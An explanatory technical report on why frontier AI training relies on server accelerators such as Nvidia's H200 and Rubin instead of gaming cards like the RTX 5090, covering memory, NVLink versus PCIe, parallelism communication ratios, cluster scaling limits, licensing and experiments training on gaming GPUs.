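# Server AI accelerators and gaming GPUs: why frontier training depends on the first, and how their supply chains differ

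## What separates a server accelerator from a gaming card

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that performs very many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games, but the chips also suit artificial intelligence (AI), because training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Companies now sell two main classes of GPU. Server accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200, go into data centers to do AI work, and gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, go into home computers. Either can train a model, but developers train the largest models on server accelerators, even though gaming cards provide much more arithmetic per dollar. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a small language model on RTX 5090s, puts the card's arithmetic per dollar at about 2.7 times that of the H200.

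The distinction also matters for export controls, which forbid companies to send certain goods or technology abroad, or to certain buyers, without a government license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has argued that software, data and algorithms make poor targets for such controls. Governments target AI chips partly for that reason, and partly because the United States and a few allies dominate the chips' supply chain.

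### What the chips do in training

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. In each step of training, a computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far its predictions are from the real text, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuits that multiply matrices. A GPU contains many copies of one processing block, the streaming multiprocessor. In 2017 Nvidia began adding tensor cores to these blocks. Tensor cores multiply whole small matrices at once. The first version took two four-by-four grids and completed 64 multiply-and-add operations per clock cycle, and later versions take larger grids. Makers state the speed in TFLOPS,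 or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. Halving the number of bits each number occupies, such as from 16 in the BF16 format to 8 in FP8, usually doubles the speed.

A large model first outgrows a single chip's memory. A trillion parameters in BF16 take up 2,000 gigabytes (GB), while an RTX 5090 holds 32 GB and Nvidia's newest server chip holds 288 GB. Training needs several times more memory than the parameters alone, because it also stores a pending correction for each parameter, running averages of past corrections, and intermediate results. A single chip would also take too long. The model that Luo and colleagues trained has only about 2 billion parameters, but it took 22,514 GPU-hours, or more than two and a half years on one card. Nvidia's benchmark for sizing its newest racks is training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) in a month.

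Developers split a training job among chips by giving each chip different examples, a different group of layers, a part of each layer, or different specialist sub-networks. With any of these methods, the chips have to keep exchanging results.

A chip sits on a card or module with its memory. A server is one computer, with one or two ordinary processors (CPUs) and often eight GPUs. A rack is the cabinet that holds servers along with their power and cooling. A cluster is a set of servers or racks on one network, working on one job. In the cluster that Luo and colleagues built, each server has eight RTX 5090s, two CPUs and a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 per GPU. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack from its Blackwell generation, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with a network connection of 800 gigabits per second for each GPU, sixteen times as much. Nvidia's reference design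 for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 GPUs from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

A scale-up link connects the accelerators within a server or rack. It is much faster than the scale-out network, which connects servers or racks to each other. Nvidia says the scale-up link lets many accelerators work as a single unit.

### Same family, different parts

Nvidia uses the name Blackwell for both its gaming and data center designs. In the conference slides *NVIDIA's RTX 5090*, Nvidia called it "one architecture that scales from data centers to desktops". The gaming version has fifth-generation tensor cores and, according to Nvidia's white paper, the same FP8 machinery as the data center version. It also has ray tracing cores for realistic lighting, which only some data center GPUs include. A program written for one kind of chip will generally run on the other, which makes training on gaming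 cards possible.

The table compares four server accelerators with two cards that use graphics memory. Luo and colleagues compiled the figures for the A100, H200, RTX PRO 6000 and RTX 5090. The figures for Blackwell Ultra and Rubin come from Nvidia's product pages.

| Chip | Peak BF16 (TFLOPS) | Peak FP8 (TFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
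| A100 (2020) | 312 | none | 80 GB HBM | 2 TB/s | NVLink, 600 GB/s |
| H200 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 141 GB HBM | 4.8 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
| Blackwell Ultra, in GB300 rack | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | NVLink, 1,800 GB/s |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 288 GB HBM | 19.2 TB/s | NVLink, 3,000 GB/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation) | 503.8 | 1,007.6 | 96 GB GDDR | 1.8 TB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
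| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 209.5 | 419 | 32 GB GDDR | 1.8 TB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s |

These are theoretical peaks, which real training does not reach. The Blackwell Ultra rates are half of what Nvidia's rack totals imply per chip, because those totals include the speedup from a shortcut for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, as labeled in SuperX's data sheet *NVIDIA GB300*. Nvidia cut Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 TB/s and its link bandwidth from 3.6 TB/s in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, so older descriptions of the chip give higher figures.

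In BF16, the H200 has 4.7 times the arithmetic rate of the RTX 5090, and Rubin has 19 times. Part of the gap is deliberate. Tensor cores multiply numbers in a short format but can add the products in a 32-bit format to keep rounding errors from accumulating. Luo and colleagues note that Nvidia limits the RTX 5090's tensor cores to half their possible rate in this mode. Without the limit, the card would still have less than half the H200's rate.

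Five RTX 5090s together have slightly more peak arithmetic than one H200, more memory (160 GB), and nearly twice the memory bandwidth. However, they draw about four times the power, at 575 watts each against 700 for the H200. The bigger problem is that their memory is split into five separate pools, so work that would stay inside one H200 has to cross the links between cards, which are slower than anything else in the table.

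### Memory

Server accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor in the same package. Gaming cards use graphics memory (GDDR), which consists of separate chips soldered around the processor on a circuit board. The short distance inside a package allows far more wires. One HBM4 stack has a 2,048-bit interface, compared with 512 bits for the entire RTX 5090. Each GDDR7 wire is faster, at about 28 gigabits per second compared with 8 in the HBM4 standard, but a single HBM4 stack delivers 2 TB/s, more than all the memory on the RTX 5090 combined.

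Memory bandwidth matters because tensor cores sit idle until data arrives. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit arithmetic rate of Nvidia's data center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double, so idle time is a growing problem even for server chips. The RTX 5090 has more memory bandwidth per unit of arithmetic than the H200. Its weakness is capacity, because 32 GB forces the user to split a model into smaller pieces, which increases traffic.

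Server memory also has error correction. Microway's *Comparison of NVIDIA Tesla/Quadro and NVIDIA GeForce GPUs* explains why games can do without it. A flipped bit in a game may spoil one pixel in one frame, but in a long calculation it can produce a wrong answer that looks reasonable. Much of the guide dates from older chip generations, and Microway, which builds servers, sells the more expensive chips, so its warnings about gaming cards deserve somewhat less weight.

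### Links between chips

PCIe is the standard connection between a computer and the cards that plug into it, and the only one that current gaming cards have. Its fifth generation, which the RTX 5090 uses, carries at most 64 GB/s in each direction, or 128 GB/s in total. NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, carried a total of 160 GB/s per GPU in 2016, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. It now carries 3,000 GB/s, about 23 times the RTX 5090's PCIe total.

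Per TFLOPS, the gaming card has about two-thirds of the H200's link bandwidth, a smaller gap than in total bandwidth. The practical gap is wider than this ratio suggests, because 128 GB/s is a maximum and, in the servers that Luo and colleagues used, data moving between one half of the cards and the other has to pass from one CPU to the second. Using a larger number of slower chips also requires more communication between them.

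NVLink differs in how many GPUs it can connect as well as in speed. In the H200 generation, an NVLink group was usually the eight GPUs of one server. Blackwell raised that to 72 GPUs in a rack. According to Nvidia, each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, for a total of 1,296. Nine switch trays with 144 ports each match that total, so every GPU can reach every other through a switch at full speed, over copper cables. Vera Rubin NVL72, the current rack, also connects 72. Nvidia plans a group of 144 for 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relays an analyst firm's report of a delay to 2028, to which Nvidia replied only that its roadmap was intact.

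Other companies are taking a similar approach. AMD's competing accelerator, the MI455X, is specified to have 432 GB of HBM4 and a 3.6 TB/s link per chip, both higher than Rubin's specifications.

As sold, Nvidia's gaming cards cannot make full use even of PCIe. Two server accelerators can write directly into each other's memory over it, but Nvidia's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, blocks such transfers between gaming cards. The data must instead go from the first card into the computer's main memory, then from there into the second card. Transfers between servers are limited in a similar way. With a server accelerator, the network adapter can read GPU memory directly, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. Data from a gaming card has to pass through main memory in both the sending and the receiving server.

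Luo and colleagues got around both blocks. They used a modified version of Nvidia's open-source driver for transfers within a server, and made a small change to another piece of Nvidia's software for transfers between servers. This is good evidence that the hardware could already do both. Microway's older guide lists direct transfers inside one computer as a feature gaming cards supported, so Nvidia seems to have since withdrawn it.

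### Form, license and warranty

The A100 and H200 in the table are modules that lie flat on a server's circuit board and rely on the server for cooling. The GB300 rack uses liquid cooling because a chip in it can draw 1,400 watts, more than fans can comfortably remove in such a dense cabinet. An RTX 5090 has its own fans and stands upright in a desktop slot. Operators can mount eight of them in a server, as Luo and colleagues did, but the card's shape doesn't make this easier. Identical spares are also hard to find later because gaming cards usually go out of production within a year of release, according to Microway.

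Nvidia also restricts gaming cards by contract. The Register (2018) reported that a copy of the driver license from December 31, 2017 had no rule about data centers, but a few days later the license barred data center use, except for blockchain work. The rule also hurt server makers, some of which had hoped to sell machines with gaming cards for much less than Nvidia's server products cost. In Nvidia's license of February 2025, clause 2.8 states that software for its GeForce gaming cards "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", and the blockchain exception is gone. Clause 2.7 forbids commercial hosting with the software, and clause 2.6 forbids bypassing its technical limits. Luo and colleagues cite the license as their reason for not publishing how they enabled direct transfers between servers.

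The restriction applies to the driver software rather than the card, but this makes little practical difference because the card is of little use without a driver. The license doesn't define a data center, so it is unclear whether the clause covers a university with three servers in a basement, though it plainly covers a company that rents out thousands of RTX 5090s. According to Luo and colleagues, the license has still kept the RTX 5090 from becoming widely available for public rental.

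Nvidia's three-year warranty against defects on its own edition of the RTX 5090 also lapses if the buyer puts the card in a data center or a commercial GPU cluster, according to the company's *Graphics Cards Warranty Information*.

### Workstation cards

The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card Nvidia sells to engineers, designers and businesses, falls between the two classes. It uses the same die as the RTX 5090, called GB202. According to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, Nvidia switches on 188 of the die's 192 processing blocks in the RTX PRO 6000 and 170 in the RTX 5090. The workstation card has only 11 percent more active blocks, but its peak rate is 2.4 times as high, mainly because Nvidia leaves its tensor cores at full speed. It also has three times the memory, with error correction.

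Nvidia sells the card in three editions. Two are for workstations, and the third has no fans and relies on a server's airflow for cooling. In *Where AI and Graphics Converge*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Gupte calls this server edition a data center GPU, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count it as one in their data. Nvidia's warranty for the workstation editions matches the gaming warranty almost word for word but omits the sentence about data centers and GPU clusters.

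A buyer who pays more for a GB202 therefore gets faster tensor cores and a warranty that covers server use. Nvidia chose these differences for commercial reasons and could remove them with a new driver and a new contract. Those changes would not add fast links between GPUs, and even the RTX PRO 6000 has no NVLink. When Nvidia puts eight of them in a server, it connects them with PCIe switches and network adapters. It rates the whole server at up to 800 GB/s, less than the NVLink bandwidth of a single H200.

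## How much data must move between chips

How much training needs a fast link between chips depends on how the developer divides the work. A simple measure for each method is the ratio of the time a chip takes to receive its data to the time it takes to do its share of the computing. At a ratio of 0.1, communication adds little time. At 1, it takes as long as the computing, and the chip sits idle half the time unless it can do both at once.

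The calculations in this section rest on a few assumptions. Leading language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of nearly identical layers. Inside the stack, each token is a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two in the forward pass, which makes the predictions, and four in the backward pass, which computes the corrections, called gradients. Each number sent between chips takes two bytes. Link speeds are for one direction, because a chip can send and receive at the same time.

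### Four ways to divide the work

| Method | What each chip holds | What it receives | How often | Can it compute meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The whole model and a share of the examples | Summed gradients for every parameter | Once per step | Mostly, during the backward pass |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | Each token's numbers from the group before, and gradients from the group after | At every boundary between groups | Yes, but chips idle while the pipeline fills and drains |
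| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Sums of partial results for every token | Four times per layer | Very little |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the specialist sub-networks | Tokens that need its experts, and results from other chips' experts | Four times per expert layer | Partly, with elaborate software |

The last column matters as much as the volume. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google DeepMind, explains which transfers hold up the next calculation. In data parallelism, the gradients of the last layers are ready first, so the chip can send them while it computes those of the earlier layers. In tensor parallelism, the chip needs the sum of the partial results from all the chips in its group before it can continue.

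Data and tensor parallelism both rely on all-reduce, in which many chips add up their results and each receives the total. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives the minimum traffic this requires. If n chips each hold one part of a sum, at least n − 1 messages must be sent before any chip can have the total. The other n − 1 chips then each need a message containing it. That makes 2(n − 1) messages, or 2(n − 1)/n per chip, which is 1.75 for eight chips and practically 2 for thousands. Each chip therefore receives about twice the size of the data, however many chips take part. Switches that do the adding can roughly halve this.

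### Data parallelism

Let the model have P parameters, and let each chip perform F operations per second, receive B bytes per second and process t tokens per step. Computing takes 6Pt/F seconds. The gradients occupy 2P bytes, so the all-reduce brings in about 4P bytes and takes 4P/B seconds. Dividing one by the other gives:

communication time ÷ computing time = (4P/B) ÷ (6Pt/F) ≈ 0.67 F/(Bt)

The size of the model cancels out, so what matters is how many tokens each chip processes between exchanges. *How To Scale Your Model* uses 1.0 instead of 0.67 because it counts only the backward pass, when the exchange takes place. Counting only that pass is the right way to test whether the chip can hide the communication completely.

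In a cluster of 100,000 server accelerators that each achieve 400 TFLOP/s and have a 50 GB/s network connection, F/B is 8,000. If the batch, meaning all the text in one step, is 60 million tokens, each chip gets 600 tokens. That batch is somewhat larger than the 40 million or so tokens that the textbook gives for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. Even so, the cluster would spend about nine times as long exchanging gradients as computing them (0.67 × 8,000 / 600). The two would take equal time at about 5,300 tokens per chip, which requires a batch of more than 500 million tokens.

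Developers can't use a batch that large efficiently, because adding text to each step makes the correction more accurate but with diminishing returns. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier research, a step with batch size b achieves 1/(1 + c/b) of the greatest possible improvement, where c is the critical batch size. A batch of size c achieves half the maximum, and one ten times larger achieves 91 percent, which is 1.8 times the progress for ten times the text. The critical batch size grows with the run, but their baseline assumption is that it grows only with the sixth root of total computation, so a run 100 times larger supports a batch about twice as large. Researchers at DeepSeek reported faster growth, close to a cube root, which would allow a batch about 4.6 times as large. To finish in the same time, the larger run would need 100 times as many chips.

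Memory rules out plain data parallelism even sooner. According to the textbook, the common Adam training method needs about 10 bytes per parameter, not counting intermediate results, so an H200 can hold a model of 14 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 can hold one of 3.2 billion. Developers get around this limit by sharding the model: each chip stores only part of it and fetches the rest just before using it. Sharding the parameters as well as the gradients increases traffic by half.

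Spreading each copy of the model over many chips reduces this traffic. With 128 chips per copy, the cluster has 781 copies, and each copy processes 76,800 tokens per step. Each chip exchanges only 1/128 of the gradients, and the ratio falls to 0.67 × 8,000 / 76,800, or about 0.07. The chips that share a copy must still exchange data with one another.

### Pipeline parallelism

Splitting by layers needs the least traffic. A standard layer of width h has about 12h² parameters, so a chip that holds k layers performs 72h²k operations per token. It receives 2h bytes per token in the forward pass and 2h in the backward pass, so the ratio of transfer time to computation time is F/(18hkB). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. At that width, the ratio is only about 0.11 even with one layer per RTX 5090 and 6.25 GB/s per card, which is each card's share of the network in Luo and colleagues'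 cluster.

The main drawback of a pipeline is idle time. Chips holding late layers wait for the early layers to process some text, and chips holding early layers then wait for gradients to come back. Developers reduce the wait by splitting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). Giving each chip several separated groups of layers lowers this share but increases traffic. A newer schedule postpones part of the backward pass to fill the gaps, and can eliminate idle time. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, it needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory. They call the extra memory negligible in large clusters, but it matters more on a card with 32 GB.

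The batch size also limits how many stages the developer can use efficiently. Suppose the developer splits each 128-chip copy in the example into 16 stages of eight chips. Each copy's 76,800 tokens make up about nine sequences of 8,192 tokens, so with one sequence per microbatch, the simple schedule leaves chips idle more than 60 percent of the time. Two stages of 64 chips would reduce the idle time to 10 percent, but 64 chips can work on one stage only if they can split individual layers efficiently.

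The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how many chips can be kept busy. Removing the idle time takes about two microbatches per stage, and each microbatch needs at least one sequence, so data and pipeline parallelism together can keep only about half as many groups of chips busy as there are sequences in the batch. A batch of 60 million tokens has about 7,300 sequences, enough for about 3,700 groups. That allows about 3,700 chips of any kind if each group is one chip, 29,000 with groups of eight, and 264,000 with groups of 72, provided all the chips in a group can share a layer. Developers can raise the limit by splitting sequences, but this adds traffic between chips.

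### Tensor parallelism

Each layer has an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes them separately. When n chips share a layer, each chip computes a partial result for every token, and the group needs an all-reduce after each block in both the forward and the backward pass. That is four all-reduces of 2h bytes per token, so each chip receives 4 × 2(n − 1)/n × 2h, or 16h(n − 1)/n bytes. Its share of the computing is 72h²/n operations. Therefore:

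communication time ÷ computing time = 16(n − 1)F/(72hB) ≈ 0.22(n − 1)F/(hB)

This ratio doesn't depend on the batch size, so tensor parallelism still works when the batch has too little text for the other methods. But the ratio grows with the number of chips in the group. For most models, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the limit at 8 to 16 of Google's accelerators. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that if each layer is sliced in two dimensions, communication grows only with the square root of the number of chips, which makes this method useful in very large runs.

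For eight chips and a width of 16,384, with peak BF16 arithmetic, the ratio of communication time to computing time is 0.21 for the H200 at NVLink's 450 GB/s. For the RTX 5090, it is 0.31 at PCIe's nominal 64 GB/s and 1.35 at the 14.75 GB/s that Luo and colleagues measured for an eight-card all-reduce with standard drivers. If none of the communication overlaps with computing, the H200 computes 83 percent of the time, and the RTX 5090 computes 76 percent of the time at the nominal speed and 43 percent at the measured speed.

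The H200 figure uses nominal bandwidth, while the last RTX 5090 figure uses measured bandwidth. Even at half its nominal bandwidth, the H200's ratio would be only 0.42. Real chips compute below their peak rate, which lowers all of these ratios. Using 8-bit arithmetic raises them unless the chips also send 8-bit numbers.

### Expert parallelism

Many leading models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many specialist sub-networks and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that as an ordinary model grows, it needs more chips but also more computing per token, so communication takes a smaller share of each step. In a mixture of experts, memory needs grow with the total number of experts,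 while computing grows only with the number in use.

Data parallelism needs more tokens per chip for a mixture-of-experts model, because the chips must exchange gradients for all the experts. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) estimates that data parallelism on H100s needs about 2,500 tokens per chip for an ordinary model and about 80,000 for a model that uses 4 of 128 experts. The H100 has the same arithmetic rate as the H200 but less memory.

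Developers therefore put different experts on different chips. Every chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, in an exchange called all-to-all, and a second exchange returns the results. The backward pass repeats both exchanges. If each token goes to K experts, a chip moves about 8Kh bytes and performs 6A operations per token per layer, where A is the number of parameters per layer that the token uses. The ratio of communication time to computing time is then 1.33KhF/(AB). DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 experts, has a width of 7,168 and uses about 600 million parameters per layer. On H200s, its ratio is 0.28 if all the traffic stays on NVLink and 2.5 if it all crosses a 50 GB/s network.

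Nvidia's measurements also show that, without optimization, all-to-all communication can take up to 60 percent of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3 whose experts span several servers. Its engineers advise keeping tensor and expert traffic inside the NVLink group and using pipeline parallelism beyond it.

### Why gaming cards fall further behind than their links suggest

Relative to its arithmetic speed, the H200's nominal link is only about 1.5 times as fast as the RTX 5090's, which is why the ratios of 0.21 and 0.31 are so close. On paper, eight gaming cards in one server would work reasonably well for tensor parallelism, and they have larger handicaps than their nominal link speed.

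With standard drivers, the measured transfer rate between gaming cards is less than a quarter of PCIe's nominal 64 GB/s, mostly because the data has to pass through the computer's main memory. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) also found in *LLMQ* that Nvidia's standard communication library left much of the PCIe link unused on gaming cards, and wrote their own transfer routines. Better software recovers part of this loss. The modified driver that Luo and colleagues used lowers the tensor-parallel ratio from 1.35 to about 0.73.

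The number of cards is a harder problem. If 4.7 RTX 5090s replace each H200 in a cluster and the batch stays the same, each card is 4.7 times slower but also gets 4.7 times fewer tokens. F/t in the data-parallel formula is therefore unchanged, and the ratio depends only on B. Every card must still receive a full set of gradients, however slowly it computes. The same holds for tensor parallelism if the groups have equal total arithmetic. The relevant gap is therefore 450 versus 64 GB/s, about seven to one, and the figure of 1.5 understates the gaming card's disadvantage. Between servers, the cluster used by Luo and colleagues had an eighth of the bandwidth per chip assumed in the 100,000-chip example, although that was a choice of network and a buyer with more money could install a faster one.

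Chips with less memory increase this traffic because the model must be split into smaller pieces. Nvidia's engineers estimate that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama takes about 12,900 GB of memory: 810 for the parameters, 1,620 for gradients, 4,860 for the Adam method's running averages and 5,575 for intermediate results. That would fill 92 H200s or 403 RTX 5090s. Recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them reduces both numbers. Even so, one layer of this model has 3.2 billion parameters, which at 10 bytes each fill the RTX 5090's 32 GB. The developer must split the layer or shard its training data across copies of the model, and either adds traffic.

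The size of the fast group also matters. A server with eight RTX 5090s holds 256 GB of memory, and its cards can reach those in other servers only over the network. Sharing a layer among 24 cards in three servers, at the roughly 8.9 GB/s that Luo and colleagues measured with standard drivers, gives a tensor-parallel ratio of 7.4. Five H200s have about as much arithmetic throughput as those 24 cards, but they fit in one server and have a ratio of 0.12.

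Luo and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism because it requires frequent exchanges, and their model was small enough to train with only data and pipeline parallelism. With about 260,000 tokens per card per step in the first phase of training, the data-parallel ratio stays below 0.1 even at the standard-driver speed. A much larger model would reach the ceiling on groups. With eight cards per group, 29,000 RTX 5090s have the peak arithmetic of only about 6,200 H200s.

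### How large a cluster can grow

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches every combination of the four methods for the fastest one on a given cluster. They used it to estimate how large a three-month run can get before utilization, the share of peak arithmetic that a run achieves, falls below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit on H100 servers was about 2 × 10²⁸ operations for ordinary models and 7 × 10²⁸ for mixtures of experts. At half of peak speed, completing 2 × 10²⁸ operations in three months would take around five million H100s. A run of that size was about 100 times larger than the largest known at the time, and they expected leading runs to reach it in roughly three years.

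Past that point, a run can still grow, with increasing waste, until it reaches a limit set by latency, the minimum delay of each operation regardless of its size. Layers and training steps must run in order, so their delays add up. If each multiplication and its exchange take at least about nine microseconds, a run cannot complete more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations in three months, however many chips it uses.

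They also simulated a hypothetical cluster in which NVLink joined all the H100s. For ordinary models, this raised the point where utilization falls by a factor of 20, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁹. Cutting every delay to a tenth, with ordinary networks, raised it by a factor of only five. Combining the two changes raised it by a factor of more than 2,000.

Their closed-form formula for the first limit, which treats each server as a single large chip, can also be applied to other hardware. For Luo and colleagues' RTX 5090 servers, with the network at its nominal bandwidth, it gives about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. This is about 30 times less than for H100 servers, but still above the largest training run known in 2024. The formula overstates the limit for the gaming cards because it ignores the slow links inside each server. The limit also scales with the fourth power of network bandwidth, so halving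 the bandwidth cuts it sixteenfold, and the RTX 5090 cluster achieved less than half its nominal bandwidth even after its builders changed the drivers.

None of these limits is precise. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that the result depends on the square of the ratio between batch size and number of layers. Their simulated limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations with DeepSeek's faster growth in batch size, which would make it too high to matter in practice. They consider that optimistic. The comparison between kinds of hardware is more reliable than any single number because both sides use the same assumptions about batches and layers.

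### Larger NVLink groups

The 72-GPU racks let more of the traffic between GPUs use fast links. A GPU in a GB300 rack can receive data from the rest of the rack nine times as fast as from outside it (Sul, Brown and colleagues, *Mixture-of-Kittens*, 2026). A rack also has more than 20,000 GB of GPU memory. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 6,900 GB at 10 bytes per parameter, so the whole model fits in one rack with room for intermediate results, and the expert traffic can stay inside the rack.

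Larger NVLink groups help more in larger clusters. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of different sizes for a 480-billion-parameter model and a batch of 16 million tokens. On 8,000 GPUs, group size made little difference. On 32,000, each GPU delivered 87 percent of the reference speed with groups of 32, but only 68 percent with groups of eight. These results are probably simulated, like the paper's other large-scale results. They fit the batch limit described above, because when a cluster grows and the batch stays fixed, data and pipeline parallelism have less text to divide per GPU, so more of the work has to be split within layers.

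Measured speeds are more mixed. When training DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's engineers got 1,233 TFLOP/s per GPU on GB300 racks and 368 on H100 servers. The newer chips were 3.4 times as fast, though their peak FP8 speed is only 2.5 times as high. The comparison isn't exact, because the training needed 1,024 H100s but 256 of the newer chips. For Qwen3-235B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, GB200 racks were 2.3 times as fast per GPU as H100 servers in BF16. That is slightly less than the 2.5-fold gain in peak speed, so the larger NVLink group brought no visible benefit at that model size.

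Bigger groups aren't always better, either. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) models a group of GPUs that share a switch with fixed capacity. Adding GPUs reduces traffic outside the group but leaves each one with less bandwidth inside it, and more GPUs have to wait for the slowest. Including this waiting time in the model makes the best group size smaller, including at a switch capacity of 130 TB/s, roughly that of a GB300 rack.

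Developers still train on eight-GPU groups with current server chips. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of B300s in which any group of more than eight GPUs has to communicate over the network, and warns against comparing its results directly with those from 72-GPU racks. A server full of gaming cards has the same limit on group size, but each B300 in this cluster connects to the others in its group over NVLink and to GPUs outside it over an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection.

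### Software, failures and cost

All these formulas assume that software uses the hardware well, which it often doesn't. Sul and colleagues tested existing systems for training mixtures of experts on 72-GPU racks. In nearly half the configurations, a naive baseline made from standard parts beat every specialized system, because engineers had designed those systems for slower networks. Their own software made a production run on 512 GPUs 1.41 times faster. Nvidia reports that software changes alone made DeepSeek-V3 training on the same kind of rack about 6 times faster in one programming framework and nearly 10 times faster in another. Those gains are larger than most hardware differences in the formulas, so an early benchmark of a new machine is poor evidence of what it can do.

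Simple mistakes can cancel the benefit of a fast link. While training *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), engineers found that their software had no information about which GPUs shared a rack. It could split a group of experts across two racks without warning, which sent traffic over the slower network. They had to make the software read each GPU's rack identity and assign work accordingly.

A single failure stops more GPUs when the groups are larger. If 64 GPUs share every layer and one breaks, the other 63 have to stop too. In a cluster of 32,000, a failure rate of 0.1 percent means about 33 broken GPUs. If each is in a different group of 64, about 2,100 GPUs stop, or more than 6 percent of the cluster. With groups of eight, the loss is under 1 percent. Arfeen and colleagues simulated a cluster with the failure rates that Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, and more than 0.1 percent of the GPUs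 were out of action 81 percent of the time. They propose letting a damaged group continue with, for example, 62 of its 64 GPUs, which held the loss to 3 percent or less in simulation. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* described reliability as a serious problem in the early 72-GPU racks. With gaming cards in groups of eight, each failure would stop fewer cards, but matching the arithmetic throughput of an H200 cluster would take nearly five times as many cards, so more could fail.

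The RTX 5090's lower cost can outweigh its poor ratio. It offers 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H200, based on an estimated cost of owning the gaming card and a rental price for the H200. With eight-way tensor parallelism and standard drivers, the gaming cards would be busy 43 percent of the time and the H200s 83 percent, so the gaming cards would still do about 1.4 times as much useful work per dollar. With each layer spread over three servers, the gaming cards would be busy only 12 percent of the time, and the H200s would do more than twice as much useful work per dollar.

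## Experiments that train models on gaming cards

Researchers have trained models efficiently on gaming cards when the models were small, the cards were few and little traffic passed between them, as the formulas predict. In the best experiments, the cards ran at 50 to 75 percent of their peak speed. The largest of these experiments used 96 cards, and the reported savings depend heavily on how the researchers priced the chips.

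### Large models in one server

Schultheis and Alistarh built LLMQ to train models much too large for the cards' memory. On four RTX 4090s with 24 GB each, it trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 7,800 tokens per second, with 54 percent utilization. A 32-billion-parameter model ran at 3,400 tokens per second, with 51 percent utilization. Most of the arithmetic in these runs was in FP8. In BF16, utilization was higher, at 67 and 65 percent, but training was about a third slower.

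LLMQ keeps much of the model in the computer's main memory and copies each layer to the cards as needed. Data moving between gaming cards has to pass through main memory anyway, so keeping parameters there doesn't add traffic. LLMQ also recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them. Each training step covers about 500,000 tokens, so the cards do a lot of computing between exchanges of gradients.

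The program's custom transfer routines made a large difference on the gaming cards. With Nvidia's standard communication library, the 14-billion-parameter model ran at only 4,300 tokens per second. On four L40S cards, server cards that can exchange data directly, the routines raised the speed only from 9,500 to 9,900.

The L40S is a poor proxy for frontier training chips because it has graphics memory and no NVLink. It ran at only 31 percent utilization on this model, apparently because it hit heat or power limits. Schultheis and Alistarh did not run LLMQ on an H100, but compared the H100's specifications with those of the RTX 4090. The H100 has 6 times the arithmetic rate, 3.3 times the memory and 14 times the link bandwidth, at 15 times the price ($30,000 against $2,000). The gaming card therefore offers 2.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Matching one H100's arithmetic rate takes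 six RTX 4090s, which together draw up to 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

Training on four cards is slow even at high utilization. Schultheis and Alistarh estimate that a 1.5-billion-parameter model would take about five weeks to train on 200 billion tokens, and their own training runs from scratch stopped at 30 billion. A common rule of thumb for using computation efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 640 billion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter model. At 3,400 tokens per second, that would take six years.

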